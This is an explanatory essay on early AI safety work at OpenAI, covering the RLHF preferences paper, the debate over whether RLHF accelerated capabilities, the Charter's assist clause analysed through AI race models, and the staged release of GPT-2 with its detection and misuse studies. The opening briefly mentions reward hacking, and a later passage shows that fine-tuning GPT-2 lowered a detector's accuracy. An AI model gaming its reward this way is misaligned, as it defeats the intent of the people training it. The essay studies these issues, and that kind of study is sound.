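In reinforcement learning, an agent tries things out and a program gives it a numerical reward. This works well for a game like chess, where a few lines of code can check who has won. Writing code that rewards a robot for cooking eggs well is much harder, and a crude version can lead to reward hacking. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge the agent's behaviour and trained a second program to predict their judgements.

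The method runs as a loop:

1. The agent acts in its environment, more or less at random to begin with.
2. The software picks two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each moment of behaviour a score, so that the clips people prefer get higher totals.
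4. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as its reward. Its behaviour changes, which produces new clips for people to compare.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores of two clips, the reward model puts the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

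If two clips have equal totals, the probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. A clip that is ahead by one point has a probability of about 73%, and one that is ahead by three has about 95%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, so that a few careless clicks wouldn't distort the scores. They trained several reward models at once and mostly asked people about pairs for which the models' predictions differed.

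The researchers tested the method on tasks that already had a score, but hid the score from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 human comparisons, the agent did nearly as well as one trained on the real score. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, where they used 5,500 comparisons. The agent learned a good deal in most games but never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than a standard agent trained on the real score, because people rewarded it for getting closer to overtaking other cars.

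They then taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, a behaviour for which no score existed. They used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

Each result with human feedback came from a single training run. For the backflip, the researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the result by watching it. The experiments therefore show that the method can work, but are weaker evidence of how often it will.

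When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start and none later, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

The method also depends on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad. In 2018 Christiano described an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument nobody can follow. People can either approve the design without understanding it or reject it and lose whatever the system could have achieved. He was working on a possible solution, iterated amplification, in which the human judge uses several copies of the current system as assistants, so that the judge grows more competent as the system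 does. He and Amodei also wrote a 2018 paper with Geoffrey Irving on a related idea, in which two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge.

### The case for working inside the lab

According to Amodei, people at OpenAI generally believed that safety researchers had to be at the forefront of AI. He gave two reasons: his kind of safety research depended on the latest machine learning methods, and a lab that was ahead could put safety measures into the final system itself.

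In 2018, Christiano said the first of these two reasons was much weaker than the second. He thought a researcher working out how to align an AI system needs good machine learning colleagues but doesn't have to be at the very best lab. The preferences paper supports his view. Its Atari experiments ran on rented machines with one graphics processor each. Each training run cost about $25 in computing, and 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. A university group with the right skills could have afforded that. But Amodei had a point about the longer run, because industrial labs already had more computing power than universities and were hiring away much of the talent.

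Christiano thought the second reason was strong. He argued that knowledge about alignment would affect how a lab built AGI only if people who had made a career of alignment helped build it. A good paper from another institution might go unread in the months before a launch.

Amodei's team, like DeepMind's, relied on papers and conversation to influence colleagues, and Amodei didn't mention any power to hold up a project. Christiano expected competition to push developers towards whatever AI worked best, even if it was less reliably safe. He saw this pressure, which leading labs with safety teams also face, as almost the whole reason that AI was dangerous, since developers that take their time will fall behind faster ones.

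Christiano didn't think researchers had to commit to one lab early. They could work at any of several likely ones and move when it became clear where the dangerous systems were. He hoped labs would by then be looking hard for safety staff. He also thought people worried about alignment should start a new AI lab only for very strong reasons, because agreements are harder to reach when there are more developers.

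### Whether safety work sped up AI

An awkward consequence of the embedding argument is that a lab must stay at the forefront to keep its safety team there, and a team whose research is useful as ordinary machine learning will help it do so. Amodei conceded a little of this in 2017, when he told Wiblin that he wasn't trying to slow AI down and that his work might even speed it up slightly, though he thought the effect was probably minor.

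This kind of research is hard to do without giving capabilities researchers something they can use. *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) describes OpenAI's Foresight team, which measured the field's progress, as one of the lab's safety teams. The team found that the computing power behind the largest AI systems had grown about 300,000-fold since 2012. Danny Hernandez, a member of the team, hoped such figures would help policymakers, but he also said they should inform research agendas, which means they can also help a lab decide what to build next.

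The method from the preferences paper, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became the main test of the charge. OpenAI used it to turn language models into assistants that follow instructions, including ChatGPT, by having people compare written answers instead of video clips. By early 2023, some people who worried about AI risk were arguing that a safety project had helped produce the most successful AI product so far, and with it the race that DeepMind's chief executive described as wartime.

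Christiano (2023) replied to critics that January in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defending his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important to AI companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more later, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway. He also thought that safety research generally accounted for a small part of total progress in capabilities, since few people did such research and they weren't trying to speed up that progress.

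A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. The critic credited most of this to RLHF, seeing it as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020. A defender of the research accepted the $10 billion figure but replied that it was only 2% to 5% of the critic's own estimate of a year's investment in AI. The defender therefore thought that AGI would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic replied that this money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment, and might count for three to five times as much.

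Both sides were guessing, and the available comparisons didn't settle the matter. The closest thing to a test was a comparison of two OpenAI models. The company had trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people rated highly, without reinforcement learning, and had used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT. The defender had seen direct comparisons on similar tasks and called the improvement real but modest. One user who had tried the older model found ChatGPT much better at conversation. Someone else noted that OpenAI might also have changed the training data between the two, in which case the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Others thought ChatGPT had drawn so many users mainly because it was free and easy to use.

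The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that the critic thought it had no commercial future. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had built it without RLHF. If so, the chatbot's behaviour would suggest that RLHF was very valuable.

They also disagreed about whether someone else would soon have built the same thing. The defender thought so, because Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have tried this or something equally good. The critic objected that Schulman had been motivated by safety too. Two facts support the critic. Schulman co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, so he is a poor example of what people with no interest in safety would have done. And, as the critic noted, the only other lab with its own RLHF system at the time was Anthropic, which people from the OpenAI team had founded.

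The claim that others would have done the same work anyway reduces the blame for speeding up capabilities and, by the same amount, the credit for making AI safer. The defender replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. That is reasonable, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit, so each has to be estimated.

RLHF probably did more for capabilities than Amodei expected in 2017, because it improved a popular product and probably brought its release forward. There isn't enough evidence to claim that ChatGPT would have been impossible without the safety team.

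How much that matters depends partly on what safety researchers would have done with the extra time. Amodei had told Wiblin that more time was always better from a pure safety point of view. But he added that some of the hardest problems might be solvable only in the last couple of years before AGI, in which case a delay would only postpone the rush to solve them. Christiano made a similar point in 2023, writing that avoiding RLHF would "at best" create an overhang, meaning a gain in capabilities that companies could later get all at once.

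Christiano wrote that people should stop treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment, and he didn't claim that all work on the method was good. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* quotes him calling it a "basic solution", which he had meant to clear the way for harder problems such as debate. By that standard, the 2017 paper was worthwhile only if researchers went on to work on those problems and the labs that profited from RLHF gave them the time and computing power to do it.

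## The OpenAI Charter of 2018 and the theory of AI races

In April 2018 OpenAI published an unsigned Charter of about a page. OpenAI said it had refined the strategy in the Charter over two years, with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. Amodei's safety team had spent part of that time thinking about how to keep AI developers from racing one another, and the Charter's best-known promise addresses the same problem.

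OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. Brockman said more bluntly that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", a remark quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which criticised OpenAI's later restructuring.

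The Charter has four principles. Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It said its primary fiduciary duty, the kind of duty a trustee owes a beneficiary, was to humanity. It expected to need a lot of money and other resources, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders.

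The Charter's "technical leadership" principle extends Amodei's argument for working inside a leading lab to OpenAI as a whole. OpenAI believed it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to deal with AGI's effects on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. Under "cooperative orientation", it promised to work with other research and policy institutions. It still published most of its research, but expected to publish less as safety and security concerns grew, and to put more weight on sharing safety, policy and standards research. OpenAI's policy team applied this principle a year later to the language model GPT-2.

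The assist clause comes under "long-term safety". OpenAI feared that late AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

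The promise to lead is in tension with the promise to stand aside. A lab that stays at the cutting edge puts pressure on its rivals, which makes a late-stage race more likely. OpenAI planned to resolve this by competing at first and stopping near the end. How much that would help depends on what makes a race dangerous.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of how a race to build AI could lead developers to neglect safety. The Charter doesn't cite the model, but it expresses the same concern.

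In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ determines how much skill matters. When μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in capability and the easiest way to get ahead is to skimp on safety.

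The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains about εse/μ.
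- It might have won without the cut, with probability 1/n. In that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so it loses about ε/n.

Teams go on cutting while the gain is larger than the loss. They stop when the two are equal, which gives

s = μ/(ne)

or s = 1 if the formula gives a higher number. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

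With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, both teams settle at 50% safety, and the risk is 50%. Suppose both start at 80% safety. If one cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about a point. The better chance of winning adds 0.8 of a point to its expected payoff and the lower safety takes away 0.5, so it makes the cut. At 50% safety both figures are 0.5, so it has no reason to cut further.

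With four teams the risk is 75%. The extra rivals don't change how much a cut improves a team's chances, but the team is now less likely to win anyway, so it expects to suffer less often from making its own AI more dangerous. Lower enmity works in the other direction. If e falls to 0.5, two teams choose total safety and the risk disappears, while four teams still run a risk of 50%. The formula gives these risks when μ = 1:

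| Number of teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. They also suggested encouraging mergers to reduce the number of teams. The assist clause resembles a merger promised in advance. If there are only two teams and one joins the other, the race ends. But if one of four equally hostile teams drops out, the risk falls only from 75% to 67%. The clause would therefore reduce the risk much more with two serious labs than with many.

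### Knowing more can make it worse

Halving enmity removes the risk from a two-team race only if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. When each team knows only its own capability, it takes more risks if it is weak. With μ = 1, the paper's formula for this case gives a risk of 67% at full enmity and 56% at half. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader takes fewer safety precautions the closer its rival is, in order to stay ahead. The risk is then 67% at full enmity and 42% at half.

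AI labs now sell their models to the public and publish test scores, so they know a good deal about one another, and the 0% figure is a poor guide to their situation. In the model, this kind of information makes racing more dangerous, yet OpenAI needs it to judge whether a rival is close to AGI, as the assist clause requires. Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledged that keeping capabilities secret can also get in the way of trust and make agreements harder to reach.

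They also listed ways to make the model more realistic, such as letting teams dislike some rivals more than others, have only a rough idea of one another's capabilities, or adjust their safety as the race went on. Other simplifications matter as much. The model has a single prize, and no customer, court or regulator penalises a careless team during the race. It also assumes that each unit of safety takes away a unit of progress, whereas OpenAI's work on human feedback made its models both easier to control and easier to sell.

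Nobody has measured μ or e, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model is better evidence for its general conclusion that hostility makes a race more dangerous. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but it can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances.

### When it pays to be careful

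The year after the Charter appeared, three people at OpenAI examined what would persuade competing companies to be careful. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) expected market pressure, liability law and regulation to do less for AI safety than they do in established industries, because buyers can't easily tell how safe an AI system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

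By cooperation they meant that a company keeps up an acceptable level of spending on safety, security and social effects, trusting others to do the same. It can go on competing in every other way. If p is the probability that its rival will be careful, the company should be careful too when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here a is what the company gets if both are careful, b if it is careful and its rival isn't, c if it is careless and its rival is careful, and d if both are careless. Each part of the formula gives a condition that makes cooperation more likely:

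- High trust: the company is confident that its rival will be careful, so p is high.
- Shared upside: it does well when both are careful, so a is high.
- Low exposure: it doesn't lose much by being the only careful one, so b isn't too low.
- Low advantage: it gains little by cutting corners while its rival is careful, so c is low.
- Shared downside: it does badly when both cut corners, so d is low.

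Suppose that a, b, c and d are worth 8, 0, 6 and 2 points. The company should then be careful only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will be careful too. If a regulator imposes a fine that takes one point off each outcome in which the company is careless, that threshold falls to 25%, so a modest fine can greatly reduce how much the company needs to trust its rival.

Askell and colleagues cited the assist clause as an example of how companies might avoid a harmful race when the leaders are close. But the clause goes much further than their definition of cooperation, since OpenAI would have to stop competing.

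Two of the five conditions look favourable, at least on paper. One is a large shared upside, since OpenAI had said that another lab's success would fulfil its mission. The other is a shared downside, since OpenAI also feared the consequences of a rushed race.

Low exposure is the hardest condition to meet. A lab that stops competing loses its position and may find it very hard to regain. Under the suggested trigger, the favoured project could have almost an even chance of not reaching AGI within two years, and other companies would be free to carry on in the meantime. The condition of low advantage is doubtful too, because a rival can benefit from OpenAI's promise without making one of its own, unless OpenAI demands something in return when they negotiate the details.

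Trust is usually easier to build when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because they can retaliate in the next round against one that cheats. *The Role of Cooperation* therefore argues that simple one-round models are too pessimistic. But the assist clause applies near the end of a race, when there may be no next round. The paper also concedes that if progress is very fast, the whole contest may be more like a single round.

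They also admitted that their model treated cooperation as all or nothing. Real companies can be more or less careful, or neglect safety without meaning to, and it may be unclear whether they are keeping an agreement. OpenAI could run into the same problem with the word "assisting". Sharing a few safety methods with a rival would help it, but much less than handing over researchers and computing power would.

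### Who would decide that the moment had come

The Charter doesn't say who judges whether the trigger has been met. OpenAI's management or board would presumably do it, and would have to estimate a competitor's chances from outside. The Charter gives the trigger only as an example of what a typical condition "might be". Its meaning also depends on what counts as AGI. OpenAI's 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which isn't the same as the Charter's definition. A project could plausibly be two years from meeting one definition and five from meeting the other.

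The words "before we do" narrow the clause further. If OpenAI thinks it is ahead, or about level, it can reasonably conclude that the promise doesn't apply. Yet a race between close competitors is the most dangerous kind, according to both *Racing to the Precipice* and *The Role of Cooperation*. The clause applies most clearly when OpenAI has plainly lost, and by then stopping would do less to slow the leader.

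OpenAI would also have to decide whether the rival was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", two terms it left undefined. A published safety policy would be some evidence, but companies have broken or rewritten such policies. OpenAI's managers would have a strong interest in finding fault with a competitor's policy, though they might have good grounds for doing so. Helping a careless rival to win would make the outcome worse, so a strict standard isn't necessarily an excuse not to help.

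In 2018 OpenAI had donors but no shareholders. It created a for-profit subsidiary the next year, and Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in it by 2024, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. Investors supplied another $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation, with its nonprofit foundation owning about a quarter of the stock. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment two months later.

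Those owners bought shares in a company that was competing. If OpenAI stopped, they could lose much of what they had paid for, unless its agreement with the rival gave it a share of the proceeds. Staff who own shares would face the same loss and could leave for other labs, and OpenAI would then have less to contribute to the project it meant to help.

On paper, the owners don't have the final say. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit keeps control of the new company. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained a commitment that the nonprofit alone would appoint the company's directors and could remove them (Delaware News, 2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition behind the open letter, thinks the most important concession was that directors must consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security.

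Much would therefore depend on whether invoking the assist clause counts as a safety decision. There is a good argument that it does, since OpenAI put the clause under "long-term safety" and justified it by the danger of a race. But ending a company's main business is also a commercial decision, and the directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh shareholders' interests in such decisions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), but ordering the company to help a rival would go much further. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told the newspaper that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

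### What OpenAI says about the Charter now

OpenAI still relied on the Charter when it needed approval for the restructuring. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) quoted the mission from the Charter as part of its case that it remained committed to the public good. Jennings then made the Charter a condition of her consent, requiring the new company to use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain lists the whole Charter, including the promise to stop and assist, among the safeguards that survived.

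In a February 2026 article in Mint, a scholar of nonprofit accountability pointed to a different change. OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement in a tax filing released the previous November. He saw this as a significant shift. The Charter's mission sentence doesn't include the word either, although OpenAI promised in the next sentence to try to build safe AGI. The deletion is weak evidence about the assist clause, which the attorneys general had just preserved.

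OpenAI's public statements in 2026 moved further from the clause. On 26 April, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) set out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them includes a promise to stop competing. Altman did expect periods when OpenAI would have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles changed, but he didn't explain how the new ones related to the Charter. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) treated them as a rewrite of the company's principles. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guide its work, while the Charter was still on its website.

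Working with other developers before proceeding is milder than the assist clause, because everyone can return to competing afterwards. OpenAI had already suggested something similar in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which said that governments could create a project for many existing efforts to join, or developers could agree to limit how much AI capabilities grew each year. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development at the frontier, Altman agreed that labs should accept a slower pace for safety. He added that "we do not mean 'stopping'", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He was talking about AI progress in general, so he was not withdrawing the 2018 promise.

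In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman argued that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. They wanted many companies to be able to succeed, and they wanted common safety standards so that more cautious companies wouldn't fall behind, as Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reported.

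This is a different answer to the race. The assist clause would reduce the number of competitors, while common standards would not change the number but would reduce what a developer loses by being cautious, which Askell and her co-authors called low exposure. Altman and Brockman's concern about power is reasonable, because one group might control AGI if two leading labs combined. The Charter's principle on distributed benefits also warns against that. But standards help only if companies follow them and someone can check that they do, and a developer that refuses can still set the pace for the others.

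OpenAI has apparently never invoked the assist clause. It may always have believed that it was ahead, or that no rival was close enough to AGI, and in either case not invoking the clause would be consistent with the Charter. By August 2026, Hassabis was telling staff at Google DeepMind that AGI felt "close at hand". That is a reason for OpenAI's board to ask whether a competitor has a better-than-even chance of success within two years, though a competitor's optimism doesn't establish that it does. The Charter doesn't require the board to publish its answer.

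## OpenAI's policy team and the staged release of GPT-2, 2018 to 2020

OpenAI predicted in its Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. Its policy team had to work out which results to hold back, for how long and on what evidence. The first big case was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019 but didn't release in full until November.

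Jack Clark, the policy director, had reported on AI for Bloomberg and wrote *Import AI*, a weekly newsletter popular in the industry. Miles Brundage had come from the Future of Humanity Institute. Amanda Askell, a philosopher with a doctorate from New York University, had joined a few months earlier. Wiblin interviewed the three at length on the day of the announcement, and 80,000 Hours released the interview in March as *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. It is useful because it records how they explained the decision before anyone knew how it would turn out.

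### Translators rather than lobbyists

Clark told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI had three main areas: capabilities, safety and policy. The policy team did its own research. Askell studied races between AI developers, while Brundage looked for ways companies and countries could come to trust one another. Clark went to Washington every month and spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to officials and others.

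Clark called himself a translator. Technology companies usually sent someone like a lobbyist or a former politician to meet officials, someone who understood government and consulted a technical colleague back at the office. Clark thought this left both sides badly informed, so he preferred to meet officials himself and describe where the technology might be in four or five years. He also said he would mostly encourage people choosing between OpenAI and the American government to work for the government.

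Officials who learn about AI mainly from one lab will probably come to see it much as that lab does, even if its staff are honest, because the staff choose what to explain. Clark's proposals would have reduced this dependence, since he wanted government agencies, academics and other outsiders to measure AI progress for themselves.

The team also advised OpenAI on its own conduct, but Clark wanted it to build "real controls" that would constrain other teams and form part of the board's decisions. He said that if 100 or 120 colleagues couldn't agree to limits on their own work, there would be little reason to think the entire world could. In early 2019 the team was only beginning to build these controls. Clark described having to win over colleagues who thought mainly in numbers, so his team, like Amodei's safety group, depended heavily on persuasion.

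### The 2018 report on misuse

Brundage and Clark had already helped to write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report published in February 2018 with 26 authors. It made four main recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent malicious uses of AI.
- Researchers should take seriously the fact that their work is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm.
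- The field should look for good practices in areas with more experience of dual-use research.
- More kinds of experts and affected groups should join the discussion.

The report also suggested that AI organisations explore different ways of publishing. Wiblin complained that the recommendations were very general and didn't make clear who should do what. Brundage replied that this was hard to avoid with so many authors and so little information about which threats would matter most. Askell thought a specific rule, such as never releasing a model, would do harm if the whole field adopted it, so people had to work through individual cases.

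Wiblin also doubted that AI would add much to existing dangers, since criminals could already trick people into giving up their passwords very easily. Clark and Brundage answered that a large fall in cost changes who commits a crime and how often. GPT-2 impressed Brundage partly because its text was coherent and partly because it wrote much faster than a person could.

By then Brundage thought the 2018 report had overestimated how much people working on AI could learn from other fields. Comparisons could help people notice something they had missed, but OpenAI wouldn't learn much about releasing a language model from a case study of influenza research. Clark described the GPT-2 release as the kind of experiment the report had recommended.

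### Four models in nine months

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text, which OpenAI had collected from web pages that Reddit users linked to and liked. This training gave it abilities that nobody had specifically taught it, such as summarising an article when someone typed "TL;DR" at the end. Brundage said that nobody yet knew how to build a language model that was good at one narrow task and had no potential for misuse.

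Before the announcement, Clark's team let people in several governments try the model to find out how worried they were, but did not reveal the precise techniques behind it. OpenAI then published a research paper and the smallest of four versions of the model. The versions differed in their number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, and those with more parameters generally produced more coherent text.

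| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the new release | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A research paper, but not the training data |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions and a simple program for detecting it |
| August | 774 million | The first edition of a report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, and said it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) gave fake news, emails that impersonate someone and automated abuse on social media as examples. They wanted time to study each version before releasing a larger one. They also hoped that other researchers would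 use the delay to prepare defences, and that the public would become a little more suspicious of what it read.

By November other developers had released larger language models, so holding back GPT-2 protected people less than before. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that, once OpenAI had described the model and published a smaller version, determined people could reproduce the larger ones.

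### The evidence gathered between releases

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. They had each of the three larger versions continue the opening of a real New York Times article 20 times, then picked the three or four most readable results. Solaiman and colleagues report that people found the 355-million version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two largest versions scored around 75%, statistically similar to the real articles.

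Hand-picking made the model look better than it usually was. The three versions are also harder to compare because the researchers surveyed people about them on different dates, according to the methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and some of the difference between versions could have come from who happened to take part on each date.

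In a second study, Kreps and McCain used a program to screen out obviously faulty text instead of picking samples by hand. They combined ratings for clarity, accuracy and believability into a score out of 10. OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. Many people who noticed mistakes explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

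OpenAI treated the small gap in credibility between the two largest versions as a reason to release the last one. That is a sensible way to judge a single release, but a staged release makes it easy to keep finding that the next step is small. Going from 355 million to 774 million parameters had added more than three times as much credibility, and OpenAI had already released the 774-million-parameter version in August.

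Text from the larger models was harder to detect. The simple detector that OpenAI released in May correctly classified 88% of samples when the generated text came from the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% when it came from the largest, compared with 50% for random guessing. Those figures rose to 97% and 93% when GPT-2 was limited to the 40 most likely options for each word. The detector that OpenAI released in November, based on a different language model called RoBERTa, was about 95% accurate on text from the largest GPT-2.

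Even 95% accuracy is too low for a website to rely on. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine text. It will catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so about five in six flagged posts will be human-written. According to HotHardware's *OpenAI's Dangerous Text-Generating AI Goes Live*, OpenAI also thought the figure was too low for the detector to be used alone. It wanted platforms to combine the detector with other signals, such as how quickly an account posts.

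Someone can also make GPT-2's text harder to detect by training the model further. One of OpenAI's detection methods, which used GPT-2 itself as the detector, was 83% to 85% accurate on ordinary GPT-2 text. Its accuracy fell to 76% after the researchers trained the text-writing model on Amazon reviews.

A team at the Middlebury Institute, in California, trained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it soon produced text consistent with each ideology. A detector developed by other researchers missed most of this text but rarely flagged human writing. The Middlebury team therefore reasoned that if the detector flags even 1% or 2% of the posts from a group of accounts, there is good reason to suspect machine-generated text.

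OpenAI's four official partners were Middlebury, Cornell, the University of Oregon, which studied GPT-2's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin, which worked on detection. The standard agreement let OpenAI read a partner's paper 30 days before submission and block it only on safety grounds. This veto was fairly narrow, but OpenAI still chose who got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral "staged release board" make that choice instead, partly so that nobody would think auditors risked losing access if they published unflattering results.

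### Looking for misuse

OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had organised hate campaigns or spread disinformation. They sorted possible attackers into three groups: people with little skill, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded organisations such as state agencies.

The staff found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no clear cases of anyone sharing malicious code and only a few explicit plans. The talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed these discussions to media coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning had apparently given some people the idea, though they didn't seem to have the skill to do much with it.

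This is fairly good evidence about amateurs, who discuss their plans in public, but weak evidence about states. The team thought well-funded groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and admitted that it couldn't easily observe them. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. OpenAI had said examples of misuse would affect its timetable, but not how many examples or how serious they would have to be, so outsiders couldn't tell what evidence would have led it to withhold the largest model.

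### Publicity, openness and copies

Many AI researchers disliked the February announcement. Some called it a publicity stunt, and OpenAI had let a few news outlets use a demonstration that was closed to most scientists. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discussed the accusation of hype. Its author, a former OpenAI intern, also recalled being shocked by how well the model wrote, when in late 2016 he had searched the output of his own dialogue system for a single plausible sentence.

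Clark didn't deny wanting attention. He compared OpenAI to a company that builds a lawnmower and opens its publicity by saying that the mower sometimes leaks oil. He knew journalists thought the risks of AI got too little coverage, and he hoped a concrete example would force AI researchers to discuss in public the worries they voiced in private. So the critics were right that OpenAI was courting the press, but that doesn't show its concern was insincere. Clark said he would be pleased if the whole field debated the decision and concluded that OpenAI had been "ever so slightly too extreme".

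The complaint about open science was more substantial, because other researchers couldn't check OpenAI's results or build on them without repeating the work. Niel Bowerman, an AI policy specialist at 80,000 Hours, supported the decision but thought OpenAI could have given a few other groups the full code and data to reproduce the results. Many of the published samples were also hand-picked, though OpenAI disclosed how many attempts each had taken. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on fast.ai, set out a case for releasing the model because its author felt that side had received little careful thought. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI on the grounds that fake media was easier to make than ever and people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

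Askell said that she and her colleagues valued openness and wanted researchers to stop treating it as all or nothing. She also thought it mattered that OpenAI had told people what it was withholding and why. Brundage pointed out that other labs had withheld models and code before. OpenAI differed in giving misuse as its explicit reason and in trying to make that kind of decision a norm.

According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling replicated GPT-2 in August. By then OpenAI knew of five groups that had done so. The Brown students published their version partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

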